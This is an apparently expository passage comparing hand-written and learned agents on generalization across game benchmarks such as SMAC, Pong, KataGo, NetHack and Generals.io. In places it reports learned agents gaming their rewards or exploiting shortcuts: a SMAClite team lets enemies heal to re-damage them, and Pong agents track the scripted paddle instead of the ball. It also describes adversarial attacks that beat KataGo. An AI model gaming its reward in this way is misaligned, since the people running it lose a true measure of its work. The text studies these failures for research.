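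Harvester was the exception, and every agent failed it on the large grid. The step limit may partly explain this. In the standard task, the agent picks up a marker from each square and is scored on the share it collects. Clearing a square takes at least two actions, one to pick up the marker and one to move, or nearly 20,000 for the whole grid. The re-test allowed 10,000 steps, so perfect play would have scored about 0.5. The plain network scored far less, at 0.04. A local view and one remembered action are probably too little to sweep a large area without revisiting squares.

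### Parking in a tighter space

In the parking task, a car has to leave a space between two parked cars, which are 12.0 to 13.5 units apart in training and 11.0 to 12.0 in the test. Inala and colleagues' programs are state machines, which switch modes when a condition is met. In one example, the car drives forward and to the left until it is within 0.30 of the car in front, then backs up to the right, and repeats this until it is clear. The rule depends on the distance to the next car, not on the size of the gap, so in a tighter space the car can go back and forth more times.

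Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines and 15 networks with DQN, and tested each on 100 starting positions per condition.

| Measure | State machines | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Average success, training gaps | 26% | 86% |
| Average success, tighter gaps | 16% | 18% |
| Drop | 10 points | 68 points |
| Retention | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| Agents that solved all 100 training starts | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
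| Agents that solved all 100 tighter starts | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |

DQN lost nearly seven times as many points as the state machines but still finished two points ahead on average. The size of the drop and the final average therefore rank the two differently, although the groups were so small that a two-point lead could easily be chance.

The last two rows cover the case where a developer picks the agent that did best in training instead of an average one. Apparently the same two state machines solved every start in both conditions, so picking a program by training score would have given one that also succeeded every time in the tighter gaps. None of the six networks with perfect training scores succeeded every time there. This comparison involves only eight agents, but it is the best evidence for programs in the re-test.

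The parking result also depends on a reward that Rajabpour and colleagues had to invent, because the original task had none that suited reinforcement learning. The reward gives a bonus for getting out, a penalty for unsafe moves and a smaller penalty on each step for being far from the exit. A different reward might have produced networks that transferred better, as it did in TORCS, but the researchers report that they couldn't find a network that did so reliably.

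### The sparse maze

Rajabpour and colleagues argued that the earlier games were too easy to reveal any advantage programs have, since an agent can solve them with almost no memory, and they proposed a harder one. Their sparse maze has corridors two squares wide, so the agent doesn't always have a wall beside it to follow. The agent has to keep track of where it has been to find the shortest way through. They expected networks to struggle with this because it calls for a data structure such as a queue or a stack.

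One study trained a recurrent network on 20 × 20 mazes and gave the same task to FunSearch, a system in which a language model writes and revises programs. After 21 rounds, FunSearch produced a breadth-first search, a pathfinder that works outwards from the start one step at a time. This program scored 1.00 on both the small mazes and the 100 × 100 mazes, while the network scored 0.09 and 0.11 respectively.

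The network never learned the small maze, so these figures don't show that the program generalised where the network failed to. The network's retention is above 100%. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, which gives an agent that rarely gets there very little to learn from. The network may have failed more because it rarely reached the goal than because it couldn't imitate a queue. The program's result comes from a single run of FunSearch and ten starting positions.

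The inputs were also unequal. Rajabpour and colleagues introduce the problem with an agent that can sense only the squares around it, but the winning program reads the complete map of walls and the position of the goal. Breadth-first search relies on this map because the next square it examines may be on the other side of the maze from the last. The program can jump between squares on a stored map, but an agent that had to walk to each one in turn would spend most of its time crossing the maze. The researchers acknowledge that their method assumes the agent can jump around, and they call the experiment a proof of concept. Their comparison has the same fault they found in the original Karel comparison, except that here the program had the more useful input.

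Tong et al. (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, provide separate evidence that learned agents have trouble with long routes. The language models they trained on shortest-path problems did well on unseen maps but consistently failed on longer paths. A sparse 100 × 100 maze would test an unseen map and longer paths together.

### Whether a good policy exists and whether training finds it

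The re-test came from people who develop programmatic policies themselves. Lelis, who co-wrote it, had worked on better ways to search for such policies in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* (Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis, 2024). The group's follow-up paper, *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* (2026; OOD means "out of distribution"), replaces the comparison between programs and networks with two requirements for generalization. The set of policies that an agent could end up with must include one that works under the new conditions, and the training or search must be able to find it.

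A network can fail the first condition because of its design. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) trained graph neural networks, which process objects and the links between them, on small planning problems and aimed for close to 100% success on new ones. A setting called $L$ caps the length of the shortest paths these networks can compute. If a larger map has longer routes, more training on small maps won't help. A program can have the same kind of limit. The language for the TORCS programs, for instance, lacks anything like the queue that breadth-first search needs.

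In TORCS, the original networks met the first condition but not the second. A network can represent slow driving as well as fast driving, but a reward that favours speed leads training towards fast driving. According to the follow-up paper's abstract, networks can match or exceed programs on all three older games once the training is right. The 2025 figures support this for TORCS, subject to the reservations about discarded runs, and for four of the five Karel tasks. For parking, they support it only on average success.

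The second condition changes for a hand-written script because the programmer finds the solution, and one who knows breadth-first search can write it down. But a programmer who tunes a script for speed on one track can cause the same failure that the reward did. The hand-written PID controller finished every lap at about 10 metres per second, and nobody has reported how often it would crash on new tracks if it were tuned to drive at 40.

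## Changed opponents

Training an agent against one opponent is a search for whatever scores best against that opponent. If the opponent plays policy $\mu$, the ideal result is

$$\mathrm{BR}(\mu) = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,G \mid \pi, \mu\,\right]$$

which is the best response to $\mu$, the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return against it. This objective gives no credit for doing well against anyone else. If two policies score equally well against $\mu$, training has no reason to prefer the one that would also beat a different opponent, just as it had no reason in CoinRun to prefer "go to the coin" over "go right".

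### Pong and the enemy's paddle

In the Atari game Pong, two players bat a ball back and forth until one has 21 points. A script controls the opponent's paddle, moving it down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above. The height of the opponent's paddle is therefore a good guide to the ball's height, so an agent that watches that paddle can return the ball about as well as one that watches the ball.

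Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested whether trained agents rely on this shortcut. They edited the game's memory so that the enemy's paddle stands still whenever the ball travels towards the agent. The ball behaves as before, but the paddle no longer tracks it when the agent has to get into position. The table gives typical scores as the player's points minus the enemy's.

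| Player | Ordinary enemy | "Lazy" enemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| Network given object positions | 19 | −20 |
| Decision trees (SCoBots) | 16 | 17 |
| People with 10–15 minutes' practice | −15 | −12 |
| Random play | −21 | −21 |

When the game was altered, DQN went from winning almost every point to losing most of them. It retained 14% of its score above random play, while IMPALA retained 90%. IMPALA scored well below DQN and PPO in the ordinary game but 21 points above both in the altered one. The human players were far worse than DQN at the ordinary game but slightly better at the altered one.

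The network that received the positions of objects instead of pixels did worst of all, perhaps because that input makes the enemy's height as easy to read as the ball's. The decision trees held up, but they were learned too, so they aren't evidence about hand-written rules. (The confidence interval printed for their score against the lazy enemy contains an obvious sign error.) Delfosse and colleagues report that earlier work had found both deep and symbolic agents relying on the enemy's paddle, and that hiding the enemy also lowered their scores. Maps of which pixels mattered to a deep agent had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so an observer could easily have concluded that the agent was following the ball.

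An agent can fail even when its opponents are removed. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs towards her joey while monkeys attack her, and she earns points for punching them. Without the monkeys and their coconuts, PPO's score fell from 13,525 to 0, while the human players' average rose from 460 to 2,431. The trained agents had learned to fight monkeys instead of rescuing the joey, so the change removed their source of points.

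### The enemy in StarCraft battles

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate learned agent controls each unit on one side and sees only what is near that unit. The team earns reward for damaging and killing enemies and for winning. The SMAC paper describes the other side as controlled by the game's built-in AI at its "very difficult" setting.

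In *SMAClite*, Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023) doubted this because the enemy units seemed so simple. They pitted the enemy against units that acted at random, kept the random seed fixed and changed the difficulty setting. On all three maps they tried, the enemy behaved identically at every setting, and the rewards matched to at least ten decimal places. They then removed the AI player from the game, and still nothing changed. The enemy was following a single "attack-move" order in the map file, which told its units to march to a given point, usually where the learned team starts, and attack whatever they met on the way.

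A learned team can take advantage of such a predictable enemy. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained policies whose only inputs were the current time step and the unit's identity number, so they had no information about the enemy or the unit's own health. On four maps, including one with three stalkers and five zealots on each side, policies trained this way with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, won as often as policies with normal inputs. At least one of the study's two training algorithms found a good policy of this kind on all but four of the maps.

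SMAC starts each battle with the same units in the same places, and the enemy then does much the same thing each time. A team can therefore win by replaying a fixed list of moves, as some agents did on fixed maps. To prevent this, SMACv2 randomises the unit types and starting positions in every battle. It also gives most units their sight and attack ranges from StarCraft II, whereas SMAC used the same ranges for all units. After these changes, a policy that saw only the time step couldn't learn to play well on any map.

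But Ellis and colleagues don't list the enemy's order to attack-move among the changes. A good score on SMACv2 shows that a team can handle new armies and formations, but it is little evidence of how the team would handle an enemy that retreats or waits in ambush.

### Two enemies that call for opposite answers

*SMAC-Hard* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) changed the enemy's behaviour. In the first experiment, ten marines fought eleven enemy marines controlled by one of three scripts. One script attacked the nearest marine, another attacked the weakest, and the third picked one of these two rules at random.

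A wounded marine should do opposite things against the first two scripts. If the enemy shoots at the nearest marine, the wounded one should step back so that a healthier one takes the fire. If the enemy shoots at the weakest, the wounded marine should step forward and draw fire while the others attack. A team that has learned one of these responses will do the wrong thing against the other script.

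The researchers trained teams with MAPPO and with QMIX, which learns a joint value for the team by combining the values of its members' actions. Within two million steps, both methods won all or nearly all battles against an enemy that followed either rule alone. Against an enemy that chose randomly between the two rules, QMIX won 37% of battles and MAPPO 39%. A team facing this enemy first has to work out which rule it is following, and may lose marines in the process.

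### New scripts after ten million steps

In the main experiment, which covered 23 maps, Deng and colleagues trained teams on the original SMAC for ten million steps, by which point nearly all methods won close to 100% of their battles. They then froze the teams and tested them against a mixture of new scripts. They also trained other teams on that mixture from the start. The table gives win rates against the new scripts for some of the maps. The averages in the last row are calculated from the paper's results.

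| Battle | QMIX, trained on default enemy | QMIX, trained on new scripts | MAPPO, trained on default enemy | MAPPO, trained on new scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines v 3 marines | 1% | 99% | 10% | 100% |
| 10 marines v 11 marines | 0% | 68% | 0% | 57% |
| Marines, marauders and a medivac on each side | 0% | 99% | 0% | 33% |
| 2 marines v 1 zealot | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 stalkers v 3 zealots | 34% | 99% | 41% | 99% |
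| 3 stalkers v 4 zealots | 75% | 79% | 45% | 99% |
| 3 stalkers v 5 zealots | 53% | 34% | 54% | 94% |
| Average of all 23 maps | 12% | 58% | 11% | 57% |

On 12 of the 23 maps, none of the four training methods tested produced a team that won any battles against the new scripts. On six more, the best win rate was 12%. Teams that had trained against these scripts won more than half their battles on average, so the scripts were beatable.

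The battle between two marines and a zealot is an exception, because a score of zero against the new zealot doesn't show that a team overfitted to the old one. The default zealot, which fights hand to hand, turns on whichever marine is shooting at it, so the marines can take turns shooting and keep it running between them. The new zealot chases one marine throughout, so that marine has to keep running while the other shoots. No method learned to do this in ten million steps, even when trained against the new zealot.

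The three stalker maps were the clearest exception to the collapse. Stalkers shoot from a distance and move faster than zealots, so their best tactic is kiting: shooting, backing away and shooting again. According to Deng and colleagues, three stalkers can beat three default zealots by attacking hard, but more zealots force them to learn to kite. Kiting works against nearly any zealot, so it remains effective after the script changes.

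The results only partly fit this explanation. Win rates against the new scripts rose with each added zealot for MAPPO and for QPLEX, a relative of QMIX whose win rate went from 36% to 51% to 86%. But QMIX's own win rate peaked at four zealots, and that of HAPPO, a relative of PPO, fell from 37% to zero on both harder maps. No one checked whether the winning teams were the ones that kited.

If the explanation is right, a demanding opponent can teach a more general skill than an easy one, even if it always behaves the same way. QMIX's results against five zealots offer some support for this. Its teams did better against the new scripts after training on the default enemy (53%) than after training on the new scripts themselves (34%). Perhaps kiting was easier to learn against a predictable enemy.

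Teams also still won some games in two other battles, one between two colossi and 64 zerglings and one between mixed groups of zerglings and banelings. The second battle may simply be easy. Michalski and colleagues found that teams from the very start of training already earned a return of about 19 in it, out of a nominal maximum of 20.

### How much of the fall is due to the opponent?

Deng and colleagues had to convert the battles into two-player games so that a script could control the enemy. They edited the map files, turned off the default attack-move order, rewrote part of the SMAC code and changed how the game carries out the two sides' actions. The frozen teams therefore faced the new scripts and these changes at the same time. Testing the teams against the default attack-move order in the converted game would have separated the two effects, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

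Teams can lose much of their performance when the game's mechanics change, even if the enemy's orders don't. SMAClite is a simplified copy of SMAC whose enemy follows the same attack-move order, but its mechanics differ. For example, attacks land instantly in SMAClite, whereas units in StarCraft II take time to strike. When Michalski and colleagues moved teams trained in SMAClite to SMAC, the average return fell from 20 to 9 on a map with stalkers and zealots and from 20 to 4.5 on a map with a narrow corridor. The conversion for SMAC-Hard kept the StarCraft II engine, so its effect was probably much smaller, but nobody has measured it.

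The paper also states that decision trees are more stable than learned teams across different opponents, though prone to errors in unusual cases. It reports no experiment on this. The scripts served only as opponents for learned teams, and none faced an enemy it wasn't written for. The results show that learned teams lost a great deal, but not that a scripted team would have lost less or won more.

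### Training against a varied group

A learned team can do much better against unfamiliar opponents if it trains against several kinds. Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *SLICR*, built a pool of opponents for three SMAC-Hard maps from the game's built-in AI and teams trained by several methods. For one test, they used only opponents that were not used in training. In their method, a network estimates the opponent's strategy from what a unit has seen and done so far, and the policy uses this estimate as an extra input. The rewards come from a formal statement of the team's goal.

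| Battle | Familiar opponents | Unseen opponents | Unseen opponents, no guess at strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines v 3 marines | 99% | 89% | 87% |
| 2 stalkers and 3 zealots on each side | 98% | 98% | 92% |
| 3 stalkers v 3 zealots | 100% | 86% | 87% |

The drop against unseen opponents was between 0 and 14 points, a small fraction of the drop in the SMAC-Hard test. The last column suggests that guessing the opponent's strategy did little to keep the drop small, since a version of the method without the guess did almost as well. The main reason may be that the method was trained against varied opponents.

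Variety alone wasn't enough, however. LIAM, an older method that also models the opponent, rarely beat unseen opponents in the battle between stalkers and zealots, while the new method beat them about 90% of the time. The guess did help in a football exercise where one attacker ran at a goalkeeper with defenders chasing. Against unseen opponents, the full method scored 37 goals in 100 attempts, compared with 14 for the version without the guess.

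The researchers who designed the method reported these figures, which are medians over ten runs. The StarCraft maps are among the smaller ones in the set. The unseen opponents came from the same general pool as the training opponents, so they may have differed from them much less than a hand-written script with an unusual plan would.

### What self-play leaves out

In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. This avoids relying on a single weak opponent, but the agent still meets only the kinds of play its own training produces.

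Training each new version of an agent to beat only the previous one can fail to make the agent stronger. In rock-paper-scissors, if the first version plays rock, the second learns to play paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. Every version beats its predecessor, yet the fourth is as easy to beat as the first. Choosing each move at random a third of the time is safe because no opponent can beat it on average. Training against a mixture of all past versions can bring an agent closer to such a strategy. In a large game, though, the agent visits only a tiny share of the possible positions, so a weakness can remain if none of its versions ever finds it.

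Playing the agent against itself won't expose the weakness either, because two identical copies that alternate sides each win half their games on average, whether they are nearly perfect or share a serious flaw.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Policies*, looked for flaws in simulated robots that had learned contact games, such as sumo wrestling, through self-play. They stopped each robot's learning and trained a new opponent to beat it, which took less than 3% as many steps as training the robot had.

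The attackers often won without playing the game well. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The attacking blocker simply lay on the floor, and the runner, which could handle a normal blocker, often fell over without being touched. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner nearly always got past this attacker, though it did worse against normal blockers. The attack therefore worked because the runner saw a posture unlike anything in training, which upset its control of its own body.

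Further training against the attacker protected the runner from that attacker. But when the researchers then trained a new attacker, it learned another way to win.

### The attacks on KataGo

The simulated robots weren't especially good at their games, and a stronger agent may be harder to attack. KataGo is an open-source program that learned the board game Go mainly through self-play, and at its usual settings it is far stronger than the best human players. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Each attacker could query KataGo's network to predict how KataGo would reply to a move.

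The first attacker exploited the scoring rules used for computer Go, under which stray enemy stones can spoil a player's territory unless the player captures them. The attacker left such stones around the board, and KataGo passed as if it had already won, which ended the game before it had captured them. This attacker could beat KataGo, and KataGo could beat amateurs, but amateurs could easily beat the attacker.

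In the more serious attack, which doesn't depend on a scoring rule, the attacker lets KataGo surround some of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The attacker then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and the attacker captures the whole group. This attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Giving KataGo more time to search ahead made the attack less effective but didn't stop it. People can also learn the attack, and have used it to beat strong Go programs without a computer's help.

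KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case the weakness came from the network's design. Some of these defences worked against known attacks, but every defended program lost to attackers trained specifically against it. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring.

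As of that 2024 study, no tested defence had solved the problem. A later version of KataGo may well resist the published attacks, but to show that it is safe, someone would have to train a new attacker against it and find that the attacker fails.

KataGo is also much stronger on average than in the worst case. It would beat almost any human opponent, so it remains an excellent choice for ordinary play. Its vulnerability to attackers matters if someone has a reason to look for a weakness and can play the frozen program many times. An opponent on a public ladder, such as the one for the online strategy game Generals.io, could also find a weakness by trial and error.

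### How opponents exploit a script

Scripts have the same weakness, as the SMAC results already show. The default enemy is a script, and most training methods learn to beat it nearly every time. The policies that saw only the time step are the clearest example of exploiting it. If a script makes no random choices and the game itself has little randomness, an opponent that has won once can win again by repeating its moves. The scripted paddle in Pong has much the same weakness, and DQN beats it by 19 points in a game to 21.

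Deng and colleagues describe a more specific exploit. The default army marches to the place where the learned team started. If it meets nobody on the way, some of its units stop there and do nothing. Learned teams hid until this happened and then killed the enemy units one at a time. Many teams won this way on a map where three stalkers and five zealots face three stalkers and six zealots. Without the flaw, the same battle is very hard. Teams trained on the default enemy never beat the new scripts there, and the best of the five methods trained on the new scripts won only 26% of its battles.

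An opponent can also exploit a script to gain extra reward rather than to win. In SMAClite, where a team earns reward for damage, Michalski and colleagues saw one team leave the enemy's medivac, a flying healer, until last. The team stopped shooting at wounded enemies so that the medivac could heal them, then damaged them again. It earned an average return of 24.6, while a team that simply destroyed the enemy would earn 20.

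A programmer who sees the hiding trick can counter it by adding one rule, such as "if no enemy is in sight, search the map". But the repaired script is still a fixed policy with its own best response. An opponent might lure the searching units apart and defeat them separately. Fixing exploits one at a time could go on as long with a script as it has with KataGo.

A scripted opponent can be harder to beat if it chooses between rules at random. In the battle of ten marines against eleven, either targeting rule lost almost every time to a team trained against it. When a script chose between the same two rules at random, the learned teams won less than 40% of the time. Those teams trained for only two million steps, so the advantage may shrink with longer training. Choosing at random also won't help if the same strategy, such as using a particular hiding place, works against both rules.

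## Results from competitions and public ladders

In many of the experiments above, the same researchers built both agents, or used a script only as an opponent for a learned one. Contests avoid this problem because each entrant wants their own agent to win, and the organiser tests every entry under the same conditions. The results show which agent plays better under those conditions, but usually not which agent's performance dropped more, because few contests also score the entries under familiar conditions.

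### The NetHack Challenge

In the dungeon game NetHack, a player has to descend through about 50 levels, fetch an amulet and get out. The game builds a new dungeon each time, death is permanent, and a winning game takes hundreds of thousands of steps. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports on a contest that was designed to set trained agents against hand-written ones and drew 631 submissions. The organisers ran each finalist's submissions for 4,096 games and ranked them by number of wins, then by median in-game score. No agent came close to winning, so the median score decided the order.

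*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) explains that each game starts from a fresh random seed, so an agent is very unlikely to meet the same level twice. The contest also rotated the starting character, which could be a sturdy Valkyrie or a frail Tourist. But the levels came from the same generator that entrants had used while developing their agents, with the same monsters, items and rules. The contest therefore resembles Procgen's test on held-out levels, and it doesn't show how either kind of agent would cope with a different generator.

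Scripted agents took the top three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of about 5,300, which the organisers describe as only just above a beginner's. Human games that end in victory average 6.98 million points. AutoAscend did much better with strong characters, and one in 20 of its Valkyries scored more than 30,000.

### How large was the scripts' lead?

Hambro and colleagues report that the best script's median was nearly three times that of the best neural entry. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) puts the ratio at more than four. The two figures probably differ because the papers count RAPH, the winner of the neural track, differently.

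RAPH was a hybrid in which a trained network took over when a monster came within a set distance, and hand-written rules handled exploring, eating and managing items. Hambro and colleagues count it as the best neural entry. A nearly threefold lead puts RAPH's median at around 1,800. A lead of more than fourfold would require a neural score below about 1,300, so that figure can't refer to RAPH. Piterbarg and colleagues describe RAPH and the runner-up, KakaoBrain, as partly hand-engineered. They treat the third-placed neural entry as the best fully learned agent, so their fourfold figure may well refer to that entry.

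Scripted agents lead by both figures. The threefold figure compares AutoAscend with the best agent that contained a neural network, and the fourfold figure most likely compares it with agents that learned nearly all of their behavior.

### How AutoAscend chooses an action

Before each decision, AutoAscend updates its record of the game, including maps of the levels it has visited, the monsters it has seen and the contents of its bags. A behaviour tree then picks one of eleven main strategies. A strategy can run for many actions, but a more urgent one can interrupt it. If a monster appears while the character is exploring, the combat strategy takes over, and if the character is then badly hurt, emergency healing replaces combat.

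In combat, the script scores 34 possible actions and takes the one with the highest score. Thirty-two of these are moving, striking, shooting or zapping a wand in one of eight directions. The other two are waiting and writing "Elbereth", a word that scares off many monsters. The damage calculations use NetHack's code and data from a fan-written wiki.

These rules apply in every dungeon the generator can build. For example, AutoAscend never strikes a creature called a floating eye at close range, which is sensible on any level. A programmer can copy this warning from the wiki, whereas a network trained from scratch has to discover the danger during play. Hambro and colleagues note that it is unclear how best to give such knowledge to an agent trained by reinforcement learning.

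### Deaths from hunger

*Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024) summarises AutoAscend's strategy as staying on the first dungeon level until the character reaches experience level 8, then descending quickly. This protects weak characters from dangerous monsters, but the first level has little food.

The script makes the character eat fresh, safe corpses until it is full. If there are none, the character eats stored rations once it is hungry. As a last resort, the character prays when it is fainting, but never within 500 turns of its previous prayer.

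About 5% of AutoAscend's games ended in starvation, and 32% ended while the character was unconscious from hunger. The character fainted at some point in 93% of games, compared with 29% for RAPH. AutoAscend waits for the character to faint before praying, so fainting doesn't by itself show that the rules failed. But the delay is risky because a fainted character can't fight back.

Hambro and colleagues link the deaths from hunger to agents staying near the top of the dungeon. These deaths occurred even though the script had little trouble with the levels themselves. They are a problem of long episodes, like the failure of the script that runs out of ammunition.

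The scoring system may have encouraged this caution. Under a median, an agent gains more by getting its weak characters to a decent score than by taking risks with its strong ones. Some entries appeared to end their games early once they had enough points. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* notes that expert players can win NetHack while deliberately keeping their score low, so the scripts' higher scores don't show that they were closer to winning.

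### Trained networks since the Challenge

Piterbarg and colleagues tested whether a network could learn to play NetHack by copying AutoAscend. They recorded more than 100,000 of AutoAscend's games, along with the strategy behind each action, and trained networks to imitate them. Some networks learned to predict the strategy before the action, and others combined imitation with reinforcement learning. Each network trained for 48 hours on one GPU and then played 1,024 new games.

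| Agent | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, imitation only | 403 | 658 |
| The same, predicting strategies | 614 | 931 |
| Transformer with recurrent memory, imitation only | 914 | 1,318 |
| Recurrent network, predicting strategies, with reinforcement learning | 972 | 1,551 |
| AutoAscend | 4,918 | 8,556 |

The best network reached about a fifth of its teacher's median score. More demonstrations would probably not have closed the gap, because the mean score of the networks trained by imitation levelled off at around 1,000 as the number of games approached 100,000.

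However, the networks saw recordings of the text screen, while the simulator gives a program much richer information. AutoAscend also bases its decisions partly on its own records of earlier levels, and a network can copy those decisions only if it remembers the same information. The clone of the Mario planner had a similar disadvantage.

Scripted agents were still ahead of learned ones at the end of 2024. *Syllabus* (2024) reported that reinforcement learning from live play lagged behind both hand-written agents and behaviour cloning, and *BALROG* (2024), a set of games for testing language models, named a hand-written agent the best at NetHack. Researchers have also continued to build hybrids. *LuckyMera* (Quarantiello, Marzeddu and colleagues, 2023) uses a priority list to choose between hand-written and trained skills, and the researchers say its results would place it among the Challenge's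 top six.

The largest training runs are more recent. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 30 billion steps of NetHack. Their agent learned one behaviour rewarded for points, another rewarded for health, and a controller that decided which to use and for how long. It scored well above networks without this division, and its score was still rising after two weeks of training.

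These results don't show whether the agent would beat AutoAscend, since Henaff and colleagues compared it only with other learned agents. They also ran their main experiments with a Monk, one of the easier characters, and repeated them with only two others, whereas agents in the Challenge rotated through all the roles.

### Generals.io

In the online strategy game Generals.io, two players expand across a grid and try to capture each other's "general", a home square that starts out hidden. Each player sees only their own squares and those next to them. A generator makes a new map for every game by the same rules. It turns a random 20% of the squares into mountains, adds 9 to 11 castles that produce soldiers, and puts the generals at least 17 steps apart.

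Learned agents did not always outperform scripted ones. HASP, a learned agent from 2018, reportedly won 77% of its games against a script called Flobot, but its training had included games against Flobot. A stronger script, Human.exe, later beat both nearly every time.

On each turn, Human.exe goes through about thirty plans in a fixed priority order and plays the first one that applies. This is much like a fallback node with thirty children, though each plan may involve a lot of calculation. Some plans use route-finding algorithms to gather soldiers or find where to intercept an attack. The script also tracks enemy armies that have disappeared from view and estimates where the enemy general is.

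In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, Straka and Schmid (2025) trained an agent that narrowly outperformed Human.exe. The network first learned to imitate 16,320 games by strong players. It then improved through self-play against its three most recent versions, with extra reward for gaining land, soldiers and castles. It won 290 of 529 games against Human.exe (54.8%, 95% confidence interval 50.6% to 59.0%), so its lead is probably real but small.

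Human.exe was not one of the agent's self-play opponents, but it plays on the public ladder, so the replays that the network imitated may have included some of its games.

Self-play with a reward only for winning produced an agent that attacked too eagerly, and experienced players could fend it off. The version trained with extra rewards beat that agent in 71.9% of their games.

A year later, a much larger training run used no extra rewards. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a randomly initialized network without human games to copy and rewarded it only for winning. It played only against the current version of itself, for seven days on four GPUs. They then froze the network and entered it on the public ladder for two months. It won 946 of 1,147 rated games (82.5%) and finished first in all ten weekly standings.

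| Opponents | Games | Agent's wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All human players | 1,069 | 877 | 82.0% |
| Human players rated 100 or higher | 158 | 110 | 69.6% |
| Mithraaaa, one of the two top-rated humans | 256 | 189 | 73.8% |
| shimatetsu, the other | 50 | 32 | 64.0% |
| Human.exe | 13 | 13 | 100% |
| The 2025 agent | 23 | 22 | 95.7% |

(The rows for the two top players include 15 later games, and the games against the 2025 agent were an unrated series. A connection failure caused the only loss in that series.)

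The new agent won all thirteen games against Human.exe, which is strong evidence that it is better. Thirteen games are too few to estimate precisely how much better, since an agent that won only 79% of such games in the long run would still win thirteen in a row about 5% of the time.

These opponents and map layouts were all new to the agent, but the rules were the same as in training. When Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 ladder games in their training simulator, it matched the real game on every square and every turn. The teams that moved from SMAClite to SMAC, two simulators that do not match this way, lost much of their performance. The Generals.io result is therefore a fairly clean test of new opponents on new maps from a familiar generator, and the agent passed it. Any drop in performance cannot be calculated, because there is no score against familiar opponents.

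The network on the ladder used a running average of the training network's weights over roughly the last thousand updates, which may have helped it against unfamiliar styles of play. Straka and colleagues suggest that the averaged network keeps some skill against older versions that the latest network no longer plays against. From the 4,000th update onwards, the averaged network beat the latest one at every checkpoint, by a mean of 65 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 59% of games. But these games were only between the two networks, so they don't show that averaging helps against other players.

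Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, played the same frozen network 256 times and still lost about three-quarters of the games. The network is therefore unlikely to have an easily found weakness, though a trained attacker might find one, as happened with KataGo.

### microRTS

microRTS is a small strategy game in which players gather resources, construct buildings and fight. It has had a regular competition since 2017, and *microPhantom* (2020) explains how the organisers test for unfamiliar maps. They announce some maps in advance and keep others hidden, then publish one ranking for the announced maps and another for all the maps together.

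Both scripted and learned agents have won. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) lists the scripts CoacAI and Mayari as the winners in 2020 and 2021, and the learned agent RAISocketAI as the winner in 2023. The script ObiBotKenobi came second on the announced maps in 2023. In 2024 an entry called TMA ranked first on the announced maps, and also when the hidden maps were included.

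The developer of RAISocketAI trained it further on particular maps. This is a sensible way to prepare for maps announced in advance, but it gives no direct practice on hidden ones. Script authors can also tune their rules on the announced maps, so the hidden maps test both kinds of preparation.

The combined ranking can understate how much worse an entry does on hidden maps. Suppose a contest uses eight announced maps and four hidden ones, with the same number of games on each. An entry that wins 80% of its games on the announced maps and 50% on the hidden maps wins 70% overall. That total is only 10 points below its win rate on the announced maps, while its win rate on the hidden maps is 30 points below. A separate score for the hidden maps would show the full drop.

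Results on a single map can be misleading. In *Gym-μRTS* (2021), a learned agent outperformed every other bot in the test on a 16 × 16 map, but it always started in the top left corner, whereas a player in the competition could start in either of two places.

The same agent also had trouble with an attack that other bots had rarely used in training. In most of its losses to Droplet, a bot that searches ahead, Droplet destroyed the agent's first barracks. The agent then kept trying to build another until it ran out of resources, and Droplet overran it with extra workers. A script whose only rule was "if there is no barracks, build one" would fail in the same way.

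*Searching for Programmatic Policies in Semantic Spaces* (2024) compared three competition winners with LISS, a method that searches for short programs. On a 9 × 8 map, the smallest of six, RAISocketAI beat Mayari in every game and won 59% of games against the LISS programs. Its result against CoacAI is unclear because one cell of the table gives RAISocketAI 100% of the wins and another gives CoacAI 50%. Even without that error, results from one small map would be weak evidence about a competition whose maps vary so much.

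### Which conditions favoured each kind of agent

Scripts did best in NetHack, where success depends on hundreds of facts about monsters and items and a mistake can take thousands of steps to become fatal. A script's author can look up most of these facts. Learned agents overtook scripts in Generals.io, which has few rules but requires judgement about an opponent's hidden plans. Generals.io also suits self-play, because both sides have the same abilities. microRTS shares these features, and a learned agent won there too, although scripts had won in earlier years.

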